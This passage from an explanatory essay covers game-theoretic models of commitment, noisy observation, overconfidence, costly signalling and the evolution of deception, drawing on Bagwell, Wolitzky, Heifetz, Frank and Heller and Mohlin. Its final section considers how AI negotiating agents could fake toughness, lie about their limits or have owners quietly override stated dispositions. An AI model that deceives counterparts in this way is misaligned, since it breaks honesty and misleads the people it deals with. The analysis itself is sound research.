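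Blurring also changes the posted-price example. Suppose the seller always gets a reading of the buyer's toughness, but with a random error. A sensible seller moves its estimate only a fraction *w* of the way from the population average to the reading. If toughness and errors are both normally distributed, *w* is the variance of toughness divided by the sum of the variances of toughness and error.

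When all buyers have about the same toughness *e*, slightly more toughness lowers the expected price by *w*/2 per unit of toughness. The lower price is worth *w*(1 + *e*)/4 to the buyer, while the additional lost purchases reduce the buyer's payoff by *e*. The gain and loss are equal at *e* = *w*/(4 − *w*), which is the earlier formula with *w* in place of *q*.

However, *w* also depends on how much buyers differ, not only on how well the seller can see. If toughness and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05, *w* is 1/2 and the balance is at 1/7. If selection then makes buyers more alike and the standard deviation of toughness falls to 0.01, the balance drops to about 0.01. The seller attributes almost any unusual reading to error, so a buyer gains little by being tougher than expected. Visible toughness would gradually disappear unless something, such as new models or different instructions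 from owners, kept buyers varied.

### Does slight noise destroy a commitment?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, reached a similar conclusion about commitments that a player chooses, such as when Schelling's buyer moves first by making a bet that the seller can see. Bagwell found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player's observation is even slightly noisy.

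Suppose a buyer and a seller can share $10. A low price gives the buyer $7 and the seller $3, and a high price reverses these amounts. The buyer can pay $1 to bind itself to refuse the high price. If the seller sees the buyer's choice perfectly, the buyer binds itself, the seller charges the low price, and the buyer keeps $6 after paying for the commitment. Without the commitment, the buyer would get $3.

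Now suppose the seller's reading is wrong 1% of the time. If the seller is sure that the buyer will bind itself, it will treat a reading of "not bound" as an error and charge the low price anyway. The buyer can then save the $1 by not binding itself, so binding for certain is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the buyer never binds itself and the seller always charges the high price.

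The main reply, van Damme and Hurkens's *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding *mixed* equilibria, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

In the $10 example, the buyer binds itself about 99.2% of the time. The seller always charges the low price after a reading of "bound", and does so about 74% of the time after "not bound". The buyer expects $5.98, almost the full $6. The reading is worth heeding because a few buyers are unbound, just as a reading of toughness was worth heeding because buyers varied.

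The equilibrium without commitment also still exists, so the theory alone does not settle which equilibrium players will reach. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves a more general but weaker result. In almost every game of this kind, a little noise still leaves an equilibrium close to at least one of the reasonable outcomes without noise.

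*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested human players in four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. It found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. This is some evidence for the reply, though it does not show how AI agents would play.

A small cost of looking can reduce the value of commitment as much as noise can. The seller has no reason to pay to check if the buyer is certain to be bound, but without a check the buyer has no reason to be bound. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the first move were invisible. The value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. It can also return when the second player chooses how precisely to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse,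 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest of this kind.

### When the claim itself is unclear

In the posted-price example, better visibility led to fewer sales because it made toughness profitable. Greater clarity has the opposite effect when the claim, rather than the disposition behind it, is hard to see. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studied two players who know each other's preferences. One claims a share of a surplus of 1. The other gets an imprecise signal of that share and accepts or rejects the claim. If the claim is rejected, both get nothing. For instance, a regulator deciding whether to shut down a factory may not know exactly how much it will pollute.

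The claimant can ask for more than the whole surplus, which is 1, but accepting such a claim would leave the responder worse off than having no deal. If the responder expected a claim below 1, it would accept regardless of the signal, so the claimant would ask for more. If it expected a claim above 1, it would always refuse. In any equilibrium where deals sometimes happen, the claim is therefore exactly 1, and the responder gains nothing whether it accepts or refuses. To deter claims above 1, the responder must refuse when the signal is too high. Because the signal is imprecise, it sometimes refuses a claim of exactly 1 as well.

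Asking for slightly less would not help the claimant. The responder could not see the concession clearly, so the chance of a refusal would fall too little to make up for the smaller claim. Saying that the claim is low does not help either, because a claimant could say so however much it had claimed.

In the equilibrium with the fewest refusals, agreement becomes more likely as the signal becomes more precise. If the signal's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the whole surplus, Wolitzky's equation gives a 38% chance of agreement. At half the surplus the chance is 70%, and at a tenth it is about 95%. As the noise vanishes, the outcome approaches that of ordinary ultimatum bargaining. In other equilibria the responder always refuses, but Wolitzky gives reasons to focus on the one with the fewest refusals.

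The claimant gets all the benefit of the clearer signal, since the responder gets nothing at any level of noise. When the two take turns making claims, each does better if its own claims are seen precisely and it sees the other's poorly. Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers, who make its offers clear, and a busy chief executive, who gives counteroffers little attention.

When the two sides bargain repeatedly, the responder can get a share of the surplus. If both sides see the signal and it is informative enough, the responder can set a visible limit and refuse whenever the signal crosses it. Both understand that failing to refuse in that case may lead to permanent conflict, and this can keep the claimant from demanding the whole surplus. If only the responder sees the signal, this kind of deterrence fails for a large class of strategies, although patient players can still make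 refusals very rare.

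## Overconfidence as a commitment

A tough agent turns down a good deal because it dislikes the deal, while an overconfident agent does so because it wrongly expects to do better without it. The counterpart faces the same refusal either way, so a false belief can have the same effect as a commitment.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. A fight would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking everything, so fighting is worth $30 to each. If side B makes a single offer, $31 is enough when A judges its chances correctly. But if A wrongly believes that it would win 70% of the time, it values the fight at $50, so B has to offer $51 and A gains $20 from its mistake. B is better off making this offer even if it knows that A is mistaken, because keeping $49 is better than fighting for an expected $30.

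Overconfidence gets A a better offer only if B sees it. Otherwise B offers $31, and A turns it down for a fight that is really worth $30 to it on average. The overconfidence must also be moderate. If A is certain it will win, it values the fight at $80, and B would rather fight than offer that much. If both sides are overconfident, no split may satisfy them both, as in Fearon's account.

Unlike the buyer who makes Schelling's bet, A does not know that it has bound itself. It needs no contract, and B cannot pay a third party to release it. But A would lose its advantage if it learned its real chances before B made the offer.

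### An investment game

Heifetz and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence selection produces in a simple game. Two agents each choose how much to invest. If one invests *x* and the other *y*, the first gets a material payoff of

(*a* − *by* − *x*)*x*

Here *a* sets the basic return on investment, and *b*, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the other agent's investment reduces that return. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, this is the earlier fishing example, and with *b* = −0.5 it is the joint project. It is not a bargaining game, because the agents have nothing to agree on and so there is no disagreement outcome.

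An overconfident agent adds a bias *t* to *a* when it decides how much to invest. Let *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.5. Two accurate agents each invest 40 and earn 1,600. If one of them has a bias of 5, it invests 42.7, and the other anticipates this and invests only 39.3. The overconfident agent loses about 7 from its own extra investment but gains about 14 because the other invests less, so it earns 1,607. The other earns 1,547. With a bias above about 10.7, the overconfident agent would earn less than if it were accurate.

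Heifetz and colleagues proved that payoff-monotonic selection leads the whole population to a single degree of bias, provided that the starting population covers a wide enough range. If agents see each other's dispositions in a fraction *q* of encounters and neither sees the other's in the rest, that bias is

*t* = 2*qb*²*a* / (8 + 4*b* − 2*b*² − (1 − *q*)*b*³)

The table applies the formula with *a* = 100. Each payoff is what every agent earns once the whole population has the stable bias.

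| Chance of being seen *q* | Stable bias, *b* = 0.5 | Payoff | Stable bias, *b* = −0.5 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 4,444 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,596 | 0.89 | 4,464 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 1,577 | 4.49 | 4,540 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 1,551 | 9.09 | 4,628 |

When *b* is positive, each agent's investment harms the other, so an overconfident population earns less than an accurate one. When *b* is negative, each agent's investment helps the other. Accurate agents then invest too little because they ignore that benefit, and overconfidence makes up part of the shortfall.

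Overconfidence always increases investment, so it helps the player who has it in both games, whereas spite helps only at the lake and altruism only in the project. Heifetz and Spiegel (1999) showed in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* that selection favours moderate pessimism instead if one side's action harms the other and leads it to take more of the same action. In an arms race, for example, a state that underrates the value of its own weapons would build fewer and so face a less heavily armed rival.

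The bias has no strategic value when there is no counterpart. Heifetz and colleagues also considered agents that always see each other's dispositions when they meet but sometimes invest alone. The same formula applies, with *q* as the share of investments that involve a counterpart. If agents invest alone half the time, the stable bias at *b* = 0.5 is again 2.65.

The counterpart must also have a reason to respond. Sandroni (2000) modelled a competitive market in which traders with inaccurate predictions lose out to those with accurate ones. Heifetz and Spiegel point out that each trader in that market is anonymous and too small to affect the price, so nobody adjusts to a trader's overconfidence. Kyle and Wang (1997) studied a market with two large speculators, who receive different noisy signals about an asset's value and may disagree about how reliable the signals are. Overconfidence can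 survive in that market. Heifetz and colleagues report that their own theorem extends this result, so that selection would lead the whole population of such traders to the same degree of optimism.

### Why experience may not correct the belief

An overconfident investor sees its actual returns, so it should eventually discover its mistake. Heifetz and Spiegel suggest that it stays overconfident by dismissing some bad results as flukes. If *a* is equally likely to be 150 or 50 each time, an accurate agent counts every result and learns that the average is 100. An agent that ignores 19% of the bad results comes to believe that about 55% of results are good, and estimates *a* at about 105. This is close to the stable bias for *b* = 0.5 and full observability. Selection would then favour ignoring some bad results, because doing so maintains a profitable belief.

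An agent can also use all of its evidence and still keep a false belief if it never considers the true explanation. Economists call such a learner *misspecified*. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, last revised September 2025) examines when such learners can spread in a population of accurate ones.

In one of their examples, two firms each choose how much to produce. The price, after the cost of production, is 12 minus the firms' total output. Two accurate firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If one firm believes that each additional unit lowers the price by only 0.5 instead of 1, it produces 6. The accurate firm recognises the kind of firm it faces and cuts back to 3. The price is then 3, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and the accurate one 9.

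The mistaken firm learns from the prices it sees. At a total output of 9 and a price of 3, it concludes that the price would be 7.5 if nobody produced anything, because 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. The true figure is 12, but the firm also underestimates how much output lowers the price, and the two errors cancel out. Its forecasts are right on average, so it has no reason to doubt them. If every firm made this mistake, each would produce 4.8 and earn only about 11.5.

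The advantage depends on ruling out the truth. If the firm considered a wider range of possibilities that included the true one, there would be an equilibrium in which it learned the truth and earned the same as everyone else. More generally, He and Libgober show that an accurate population is never certain to lose to newcomers who consider everything it considers and more.

A misspecified learner can do better than an agent with a fixed false belief, because different games call for different commitments. In a numerical example from He and Libgober, agents face one of two games with equal probability and do not know which. Agents with accurate beliefs win a prize 30% of the time in one game and 40% in the other, for an average of 35%. A newcomer with an *illusion of control* believes that its results depend only on its own action. It infers from those results which game it is in, commits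 to the best action for that game, and wins 30% of the time in the first game and 50% in the second, for an average of 40%. No fixed belief guarantees an average above 32.5%, although some could do better in a favourable equilibrium.

A misspecified learner's success can also depend on how common its kind is, because its beliefs depend on whom it meets. He and Libgober illustrate this with an investment game. In one set of payoffs that fits the game, two agents that invest little earn 2 each, and two that invest a lot earn 2.5 each. If only one invests a lot, it earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. The misspecified agents exaggerate how much joint investment adds. While they are rare, they learn mainly from accurate agents, who invest little. They then exaggerate so much that they invest a lot even with accurate agents, and earn 0.5. Once they are common, they learn mainly from one another and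 exaggerate less, so they invest a lot only with their own kind and earn 2.5, while accurate agents earn 2.

In all these examples, agents can tell which kind of opponent they face. If they never can, and there is only one game to play, accurate agents cannot do strictly worse in equilibrium than a misspecified newcomer, as He and Libgober show.

### False beliefs about the other side

An agent may also be wrong about what its counterpart will do. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) give each player a rule that turns the opponent's actual strategy into a distorted belief about it. In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to its distorted belief, and neither could gain from a different distortion.

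Mistaken beliefs about the other agent's investment can have the same effect as overconfidence about returns. In the investment game with *b* = 0.5, an agent that underestimates the other's investment by 10.5 makes the same choices as one that overestimates *a* by 5.26. With *b* = −0.5, overestimating the other's investment by 18.2 has the same effect as overestimating *a* by 9.09. In both cases, the agent believes the other is behaving more favourably than it is.

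Heller and Winter find this kind of wishful thinking in two large classes of games, those with strategic complements and those with strategic substitutes. They find pessimism in a less common class, where one player responds to an increase in the other's action with an increase and the other responds with a cut. An example is a market in which one firm sets quantity and its rival sets price.

They also prove that every game has a biased-belief equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and the other has accurate beliefs and adapts. The stubborn player believes the same thing about the opponent whatever the opponent does. It always plays the action it would choose if it could commit first, from among the actions that make sense against at least some behaviour by the opponent. Its fixed belief gives it the same advantage that the bet gave Schelling's buyer.

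For overconfidence to work as a commitment, the agent must act on its belief, and the counterpart must respond to that belief. Heller and Winter do not model how beliefs come to bind an agent, but they suggest that people may avoid sources that would correct them, follow an ideology, or have a trait such as narcissism. Each of these also gives others some evidence of the bias. The theory makes sharp predictions only if it restricts which distortions are possible and how opponents react to a change in them, because otherwise a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium.

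### When nobody needs to see the bias

Overconfidence can also spread when rivals don't know about it. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one does, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both lose *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each individual misjudges the other's strength by some random error and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger.

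This rule is too cautious when the resource is valuable. Suppose *r* is $10 and *c* is $4, and an individual has a 40% chance of winning a fight against a rival that claims half the time. Claiming brings in $10 if the rival doesn't claim and leads to a fight worth 0.4 × $10 − $4 = $0 if it does, so claiming is worth $5 on average. An overconfident individual makes the claim, while one that correctly believes it is weaker walks away with nothing.

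Johnson and Fowler found that the outcome depends on the ratio of *r* to *c*. When all errors are the same size, everyone becomes overconfident by that amount if *r*/*c* is above 1.5. When errors follow a normal distribution, people become overconfident above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfident below it, so accurate self-assessment is stable only at the threshold itself. The threshold falls to about 0.45 if the winners' cost is only a fifth of the losers'. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes the stable bias larger in either direction.

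Johnson and Fowler's result is consistent with the finding that unseen preferences cannot sustain behaviour that is a mistake in material terms. That finding compares biased agents with agents that choose the best available action. The unbiased individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model do not choose the best action because they follow a crude rule, and overconfidence compensates for it. An agent that could calculate the expected value of a claim would get the same benefit with accurate beliefs, so the model gives less reason to expect overconfidence in agents that calculate well.

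In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated states at war and similarly found that overconfident ones came to predominate under widely varying conditions. They left out deterrence and the better bargains that visible confidence might bring, so they argued that the real advantage of overconfidence could be larger. But two overconfident states may fail to reach any bargain, as in the $100 example.

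Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, added bluffing, or pretended strength, to Johnson and Fowler's contest. Each player competes with its neighbours in a network and copies the traits of successful ones. A player's overconfidence affects only its own decision to make a claim, while its bluff makes it look stronger to rivals. Without punishment, both traits rise to high levels. Bluffing spreads first because it makes rivals back off at once, which then makes overconfidence advantageous. When fights expose players' real abilities and bluffers are likely to lose both traits as a punishment, overconfidence falls sharply and can almost disappear, but bluffing is harder to suppress.

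*An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* (Gannon and Zhang, 2020) compares confidence that opponents can see with confidence they can't, using a single game. Each player has an even chance of winning a fight, but players differ in how likely they think they are to win. In one example, the winner gets 6 and the loser gets 3, and each player loses 2 by fighting. A player that does not fight gets 3, and one that fights unopposed gets 6. Against an opponent that is sure to fight, a player that judges its chances accurately expects only 2.5 from fighting, so it backs down. A player that puts its chance of winning above two thirds always fights.

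When players see each other's confidence, overconfidence works as a commitment, because accurate players give way to it. The proportion of players who always fight settles between 75% and 86% in this example, depending on how the other players treat each other. At 75%, everyone averages about 3.4, whereas two accurate players would average 4.5 if one of them always gave way.

When players cannot see each other's confidence, the equilibrium has a player fighting 86% of the time on average, and everyone expects to earn 3. Gannon and Zhang show that at least two thirds of players in such games are overconfident, unless a substantial group has exactly accurate beliefs. But accurate players earn just as much by fighting some of the time, and a population of them who each fight 86% of the time would satisfy the same equilibrium condition. Unseen overconfidence survives in this model because it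 doesn't lower a player's payoff, so even a small penalty for misjudging one's ability could eliminate it. Gannon and Zhang confirm that overconfident players die out if the cost of fighting rises with the size of their error.

### Evidence from people

In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) changed people's confidence and then had them bargain. They gave 190 participants at the University of Lausanne either an easy or a hard general-knowledge quiz. People tend to overlook that an easy quiz is easy for everyone, so those who took it overestimated their rank in a group of 24 by about two places on average. Those who took the hard quiz underestimated theirs by about 1.6.

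Participants then bargained in pairs who had taken the same quiz. They had ten minutes to divide 39 Swiss francs if the pair had done well, or 20 francs if it had not. They knew which of them had the better score, and neither got anything from the division if they failed to agree. After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one, though the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.076, one-sided). Seven of the nine failures came from the 25 easy-quiz pairs dividing the smaller sum, a failure rate of 28%. All 22 easy-quiz pairs dividing the larger sum reached a deal.

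Participants also said what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. After the easy quiz, the shares the two members of each pair assigned themselves added up to 116% of the money on average, compared with 108% after the hard quiz. The pairs with the high failure rate conceded less, though their first demands were not unusually incompatible. They gave up 6% of the money on average between their first demand and the outcome, while pairs with the easy quiz and the larger sum gave up 16%.

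Earlier experiments found similar drawbacks. Colzani and Santos-Pinto describe work by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) in which participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Each side's prediction of the court award favoured its own case, and the gap between the predictions made a settlement harder to reach. Neal and Bazerman (1985) found that optimistic negotiators in simulated labour talks made fewer concessions and reached fewer agreements than realistic ones.

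These results fit the prediction that deals fail when both sides are overconfident, but they do not establish that an overconfident bargainer gains when bargaining with an accurate one. In the Lausanne experiment, both members of each pair received the same treatment, and they could learn about each other's confidence only through the offers. A direct test would pair people who had taken different quizzes, tell some of them about the other's confidence, and compare what each side earned.

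The evidence that greater confidence helps people persuade is more direct. *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, by van der Weele and Schwardmann, describes an experiment in which people became more confident about themselves when they could profit from persuading others, and this confidence made them more persuasive. The benefit came from the audience's response to their confidence, as the theory of visible dispositions requires, but persuading an audience is different from making a counterpart concede.

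All of these experiments used people. A language model that overrates its position in a debate or negotiation may just be making an error. If two copies of a model each put their chance of winning a debate at 70%, they cannot both be right, but this does not show that either copy gains from its overconfidence. To test for a strategic gain, an experimenter could give one agent an inflated estimate of its disagreement outcome, show this estimate to the counterpart in a random half of the negotiations, and compare the agent's material payoff with that of an accurate agent. If overconfidence works as a commitment, the agent should gain only when the counterpart sees the estimate. If it gains equally when the estimate is hidden, the bias is more likely to be correcting overly cautious bargaining, as in Johnson and Fowler's model.

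## Showing, exaggerating and faking a disposition

An agent could show its counterpart an inflated estimate while bargaining on the figure it actually believes. It could fake toughness in the same way. In the posted-price example with full observability, a buyer with a toughness of 1/3 brings the price down to 0.33 and earns 0.167. A buyer that only looked this tough would pay the same price but make every worthwhile purchase, and so earn 0.222. If faking toughness carries no penalty, selection should favour buyers that fake it.

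### Why free displays stop working

As more buyers fake toughness, looking tough becomes weaker evidence of being tough. Once nearly every buyer looks tough but hardly any are, the seller ignores how buyers look and charges 0.50 again, and buyers go back to earning 0.125.

Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, apply this argument to false beliefs. In their main example, two players have these material payoffs (the labels are added here, and the first player's payoff comes first):

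| | Second player trusts | Second player is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| First player keeps faith | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player always earns 1 more by exploiting than by keeping faith. The second player knows this and is cautious, so each gets 1. Now suppose some first players visibly misjudge the game and think keeping faith earns them more. If they act on that belief, the second player can safely trust them, and both get 2. Because the mistake raises their payoff from 1 to 2, it spreads.

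But selection depends on what agents earn, not on whether their actions fit their beliefs. A newcomer with the same visible mistake who exploits anyway gets 3. As such newcomers spread, second players learn that the mistake no longer predicts behaviour, and the outcome returns to 1 each. Acemoglu and Yildiz conclude that false beliefs may well persist, but that other biases will evolve to cancel them, so that agents end up acting as if they were rational.

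The counterpart can see what an agent believes but not how the agent turns beliefs into actions, and a belief commits the agent only if something makes the agent act on it. This is a serious objection to overconfidence as a commitment, because the models in which overconfidence benefits the agent assume that the agent acts on its beliefs.

Ignorance is a partial exception, since an agent cannot act on a difference it does not perceive. In another of their examples, two players can get 3 each by cooperating, but one of them can cheat, which yields 5 half the time and 0 otherwise. If both players always know which case they are in, cooperation breaks down whenever cheating would yield 5, and they average 1.5 at best. If neither can tell, cheating yields only 2.5 on average, so they always cooperate. This ignorance can be stable, because a newcomer who visibly learns to tell the cases apart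 loses the other player's cooperation. It stops being stable if agents can learn the difference in secret.

### A display that costs something

Heifetz and colleagues accept that opponents would ignore a free signal, and ask what happens when deception has a price. They return to the investment game, in which an agent with an overconfidence of *t* overestimates the basic return *a* by that amount. Each agent now also has a display *m*, which is the bias it appears to have. If the display differs from the real bias, the agent pays

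*c*(*t* − *m*)²

where *c* sets how expensive deception is. Bias and display are separate traits, and selection acts on both. When two agents meet, they see each other's displays, infer what they can about the real biases, and then invest.

Consider an agent that shows a given *m*. The display alone determines how the counterpart responds, so the agent only has to find the cheapest way of keeping it up. A real bias of *t* makes it invest too much, which costs it *t*²/4. Faking the rest costs *c*(*t* − *m*)². The sum of the two is smallest when

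*m*/*t* = (1 + 4*c*)/(4*c*)

This ratio is always above 1, so agents show more bias than they have. With *c* = 0.25, a unit of real bias and a unit of pretence lower an agent's payoff equally, and the mixture that lowers it least is half of each. The table shows the outcome of selection when *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.5, so that each agent's investment harms the other. The payoffs are net of the loss from the display.

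| Cost of deception *c* | Real bias *t* | Displayed bias *m* | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 5.33 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.33 | 1,598 |
| 0.25 | 2.65 | 5.30 | 1,575 |
| 1 | 4.22 | 5.28 | 1,561 |
| very large | 5.26 | 5.26 | 1,551 |

At *c* = 0.25, everyone correctly infers that an agent displaying a bias of 5.30 has a true bias of about 2.65. But no agent gains by displaying its true bias, because counterparts would take a display of 2.65 to mean a bias of 1.32.

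When deception greatly reduces the deceiver's payoff, the displayed bias matches the real one, as under full observability. When it reduces the payoff only slightly, the real bias almost vanishes but the display does not shrink. Each unit of display then has little effect on the counterpart's beliefs, but it also lowers the payoff very little, and both effects shrink together. The display loses all meaning only when deception does not reduce the payoff at all.

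The formula for the real bias is the same as under partial observability, with 4*c*/(1 + 4*c*) in place of *q*. A deception cost of 0.25 therefore produces the same real bias as a 50% chance of being seen. A low deception cost makes this population richer because it removes the reason to be overconfident. In the joint project, where overconfidence corrects for too little investment, a low deception cost would make everyone poorer.

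All this rests on one example. Heifetz and colleagues did not attempt a general theorem, because games with signals usually have many equilibria. They also assumed the cost instead of deriving it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* similarly assumes a cost of lying in messages, which rises ever faster as the lie grows, and finds that this turns cheap talk into a form of costly signalling.

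To be informative, a display must be harder for those who lack the trait than for those who have it; being hard for everyone is not enough. *Signs of character*, which recasts Hume's theory of moral action as a signalling model, shows that a good deed reveals good character only if people of bad character find it too distasteful to copy.

Dawson and de Meza use the same principle to explain human overconfidence, according to the University of Bath. In their theory, inflated self-belief leads to mistakes, but able people make fewer or less damaging ones, so self-belief remains a sign of ability. Others discount it, and therefore underestimate anyone who isn't overconfident. They add that people "talk confidently but act cautiously", because a hidden aversion to losses holds them back. This looks like the cancelling bias that Acemoglu and Yildiz predicted, except that it cancels only part of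 the overconfidence. But self-belief in this theory signals ability, and a counterpart can't infer from someone's ability that they will refuse a low offer.

### A conscience that shows

The best-known argument for having a disposition that is hard to fake concerns honesty. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a blush may expose a lie, but being known as a blusher is an advantage where people need to trust each other. A conscience would solve the commitment problem that Fearon's states faced, because it makes a person keep a promise even when doing so is no longer in their interest.

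*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's model, gives a numerical example. Some people are honest and the others cheat whenever they can. Two partners in a joint venture earn 3 each if both are honest and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 4 and the other earns 1. A more limited venture that needs no trust always pays 2. Partners meet only once, so nobody can punish a cheat afterwards.

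Everyone gives off some sign of their character, such as a tone of voice. The sign averages 3 on a numerical scale for honest people and 2 for dishonest people, who imitate the honest imperfectly. Chance moves each person's sign up or down by as much as 2, so anyone above 4 is certainly honest and anyone below 1 is certainly dishonest. An observer can only estimate how likely someone between those values is to be honest. An honest person does better in the joint venture than in the limited one if the partner is more likely than not to be honest. Since everybody wants the most trustworthy-looking partner, people pair with someone whose sign is about as good as their own.

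Suppose honest people are very rare. People then trust only a sign above 4, which about 14% of honest people have. Those people find each other and earn 3, while everybody else settles for 2. Honest people average 2.14, so they spread. If cheats are very rare instead, people trust any sign above 1. About 86% of cheats have one and earn 4, so cheats average 3.7 against 3 for the honest, and the cheats spread. Between these extremes is a mix where the two types do equally well, and the population settles there.

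So a conscience can survive without any later reward or punishment, but it does not spread to everyone. How far it spreads depends on how well cheats can imitate its sign. If they could not imitate it at all, honest people would trade only with each other and drive the cheats out, while perfect imitation would make the sign useless for telling the two apart.

### Successful signals attract mimics

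The weak point of Frank's model is that its cheats never get better at imitation. The review compares them to viceroy butterflies, which mimic monarchs. The monarch stores poison, and predators learn to avoid its wing pattern. The viceroy has a similar pattern but, on this account, no poison. Its copy is imperfect, but it survives because inspecting it closely takes predators a lot of effort.

Robson and Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object that signals such as a tightened lip or a flash of the eyes evolved, and so did their connection with the emotions behind them. Mimicry is common among animals and people, so a theory cannot assume that it is impossible. In their view, the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete until it explains preferences, signals and reactions to signals together.

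The secret handshake, a signal by which newcomers in the prisoner's dilemma recognise each other and cooperate, soon becomes worth faking. A mimic that gives the signal and defects earns 3 from every cooperator it meets. Mimics spread until the signal no longer protects anyone, and the population returns to defection, where another new signal could start the process again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) analysed cycles in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, with free messages.

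### When the skill of deceiving evolves too

Heller and Mohlin built a model in which agents inherit both their preferences and a level of skill at deception. Every level above the lowest reduces an agent's fitness, and higher levels reduce it more. When two agents meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences exactly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. The victim then chooses the best response to that false belief. If neither agent deceives the other, as is always the case when they are equally skilled, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

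The main theorem is that, even with such powerful deception, a population in almost every game of this kind can be stable only if everyone takes the *efficient* action, the one that gives the two players the largest combined material payoff. Otherwise, newcomers with the same skill as some existing type could invade by using a secret handshake.

If the game includes some way of punishing a deviator, the efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating against an agent who keeps to the efficient action is no larger than the *effective cost of deception*. The effective cost of deception is the cost of a skill level divided by its chance of deceiving an unskilled agent, at the level where this ratio is smallest. In bargaining, a side can punish by insisting on the whole surplus.

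In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Suppose the only useful skill lowers its user's payoff by 0.6. Its effective cost is 0.6 divided by its success rate. If the skill works half the time, the effective cost is 1.2, and a skilled newcomer averages 2.5 against cooperators, keeps 1.9 after subtracting the 0.6, and dies out. If it works 80% of the time, the effective cost is 0.75 and the newcomer keeps 2.2, so neither cooperation nor anything else is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle forever between naive cooperation and a mixture of skill levels that plays inefficiently.

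In the stable case, nobody deceives or has any skill at deception, because the skill would use resources without any benefit when everyone behaves alike. Deception matters only because deceptive newcomers could enter the population. The incumbents keep them out by trusting conditionally, as in the parental-care game, and by punishing anyone whose preferences visibly allow for defection.

This cooperation is fragile because it requires agents to see each other's preferences perfectly and fail to deceive each other. If each sees the other's preferences with a probability below 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much payoff an agent must give up to deceive. If that probability is also above zero, no other outcome is stable in that game either. An efficient outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium of the material game remains stable at any level of observability,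 because no agent can gain by deviating alone.

In some exceptional games, deceivers and victims can coexist. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a skill that lowers its holder's payoff by 1 always deceives the unskilled. If 90% of the population has the skill, a skilled agent wins one encounter in ten and loses 1 for having the skill, for a total of −0.9. An unskilled agent loses nine encounters in ten, which also comes to −0.9. The population is stable, although everyone would get 0 if nobody had the skill. A small random change to the payoffs removes this result.

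The model probably exaggerates how well deception works, because its victims never learn to distrust a convincing story. In the costly-signal model, by contrast, counterparts discount every display by the right amount. Real negotiators are presumably somewhere in between.

### Which displays are hard for an AI agent to fake

These models describe people and animals, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Experiments are needed to measure how often language models lie in negotiations and how often lies deceive them. But the models are a reason to ask how much more an agent without the disposition must give up to produce any given display.

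Most of what an agent writes would be just as easy to write if it were false. Rowan's agent could have announced that it would never pay more than $60 for the bicycle, whether or not that was true. Anger, stubbornness and regret are equally easy to fake in text. People find some of these hard to fake in person because the body reacts involuntarily, for example by blushing, but a written message doesn't show such reactions. The cowboy's voice came from a line of instructions, and another line could have made him sound immovable. An agent can just as easily invent the skills it lists on its own card.

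Traits of the underlying model are harder to fake. A counterpart with access to the same model can test how it behaves, and a developer that published a false description would risk discovery by thousands of customers. However, the argument of Acemoglu and Yildiz applies especially here, because the counterpart may know the model's tendencies well and still not see the owner's instructions, which can tell a stubborn model to give way at the last moment. A model's tendency works as a commitment only if the owner cannot override it. The fixed rules in a developer's published specification come closer to meeting this condition than behaviour that customers may adjust, provided that training has made the model follow those rules.

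Ignorance has the same difficulty. An owner can easily withhold the highest acceptable price from an agent, which then cannot reveal it. But the other side cannot see the agent's prompt, so it has no reason to believe an agent that claims not to know the price.

Actions can be more convincing than text. Schelling's bet is a good display because only a faker stands to lose money on it. If Rowan had staked $50 on never paying more than $60, a buyer who would have refused anyway would lose nothing, while one who was bluffing and gave in would lose the $50. The seller must still be able to confirm the arrangement, as with a limit written into code that the other side can verify.

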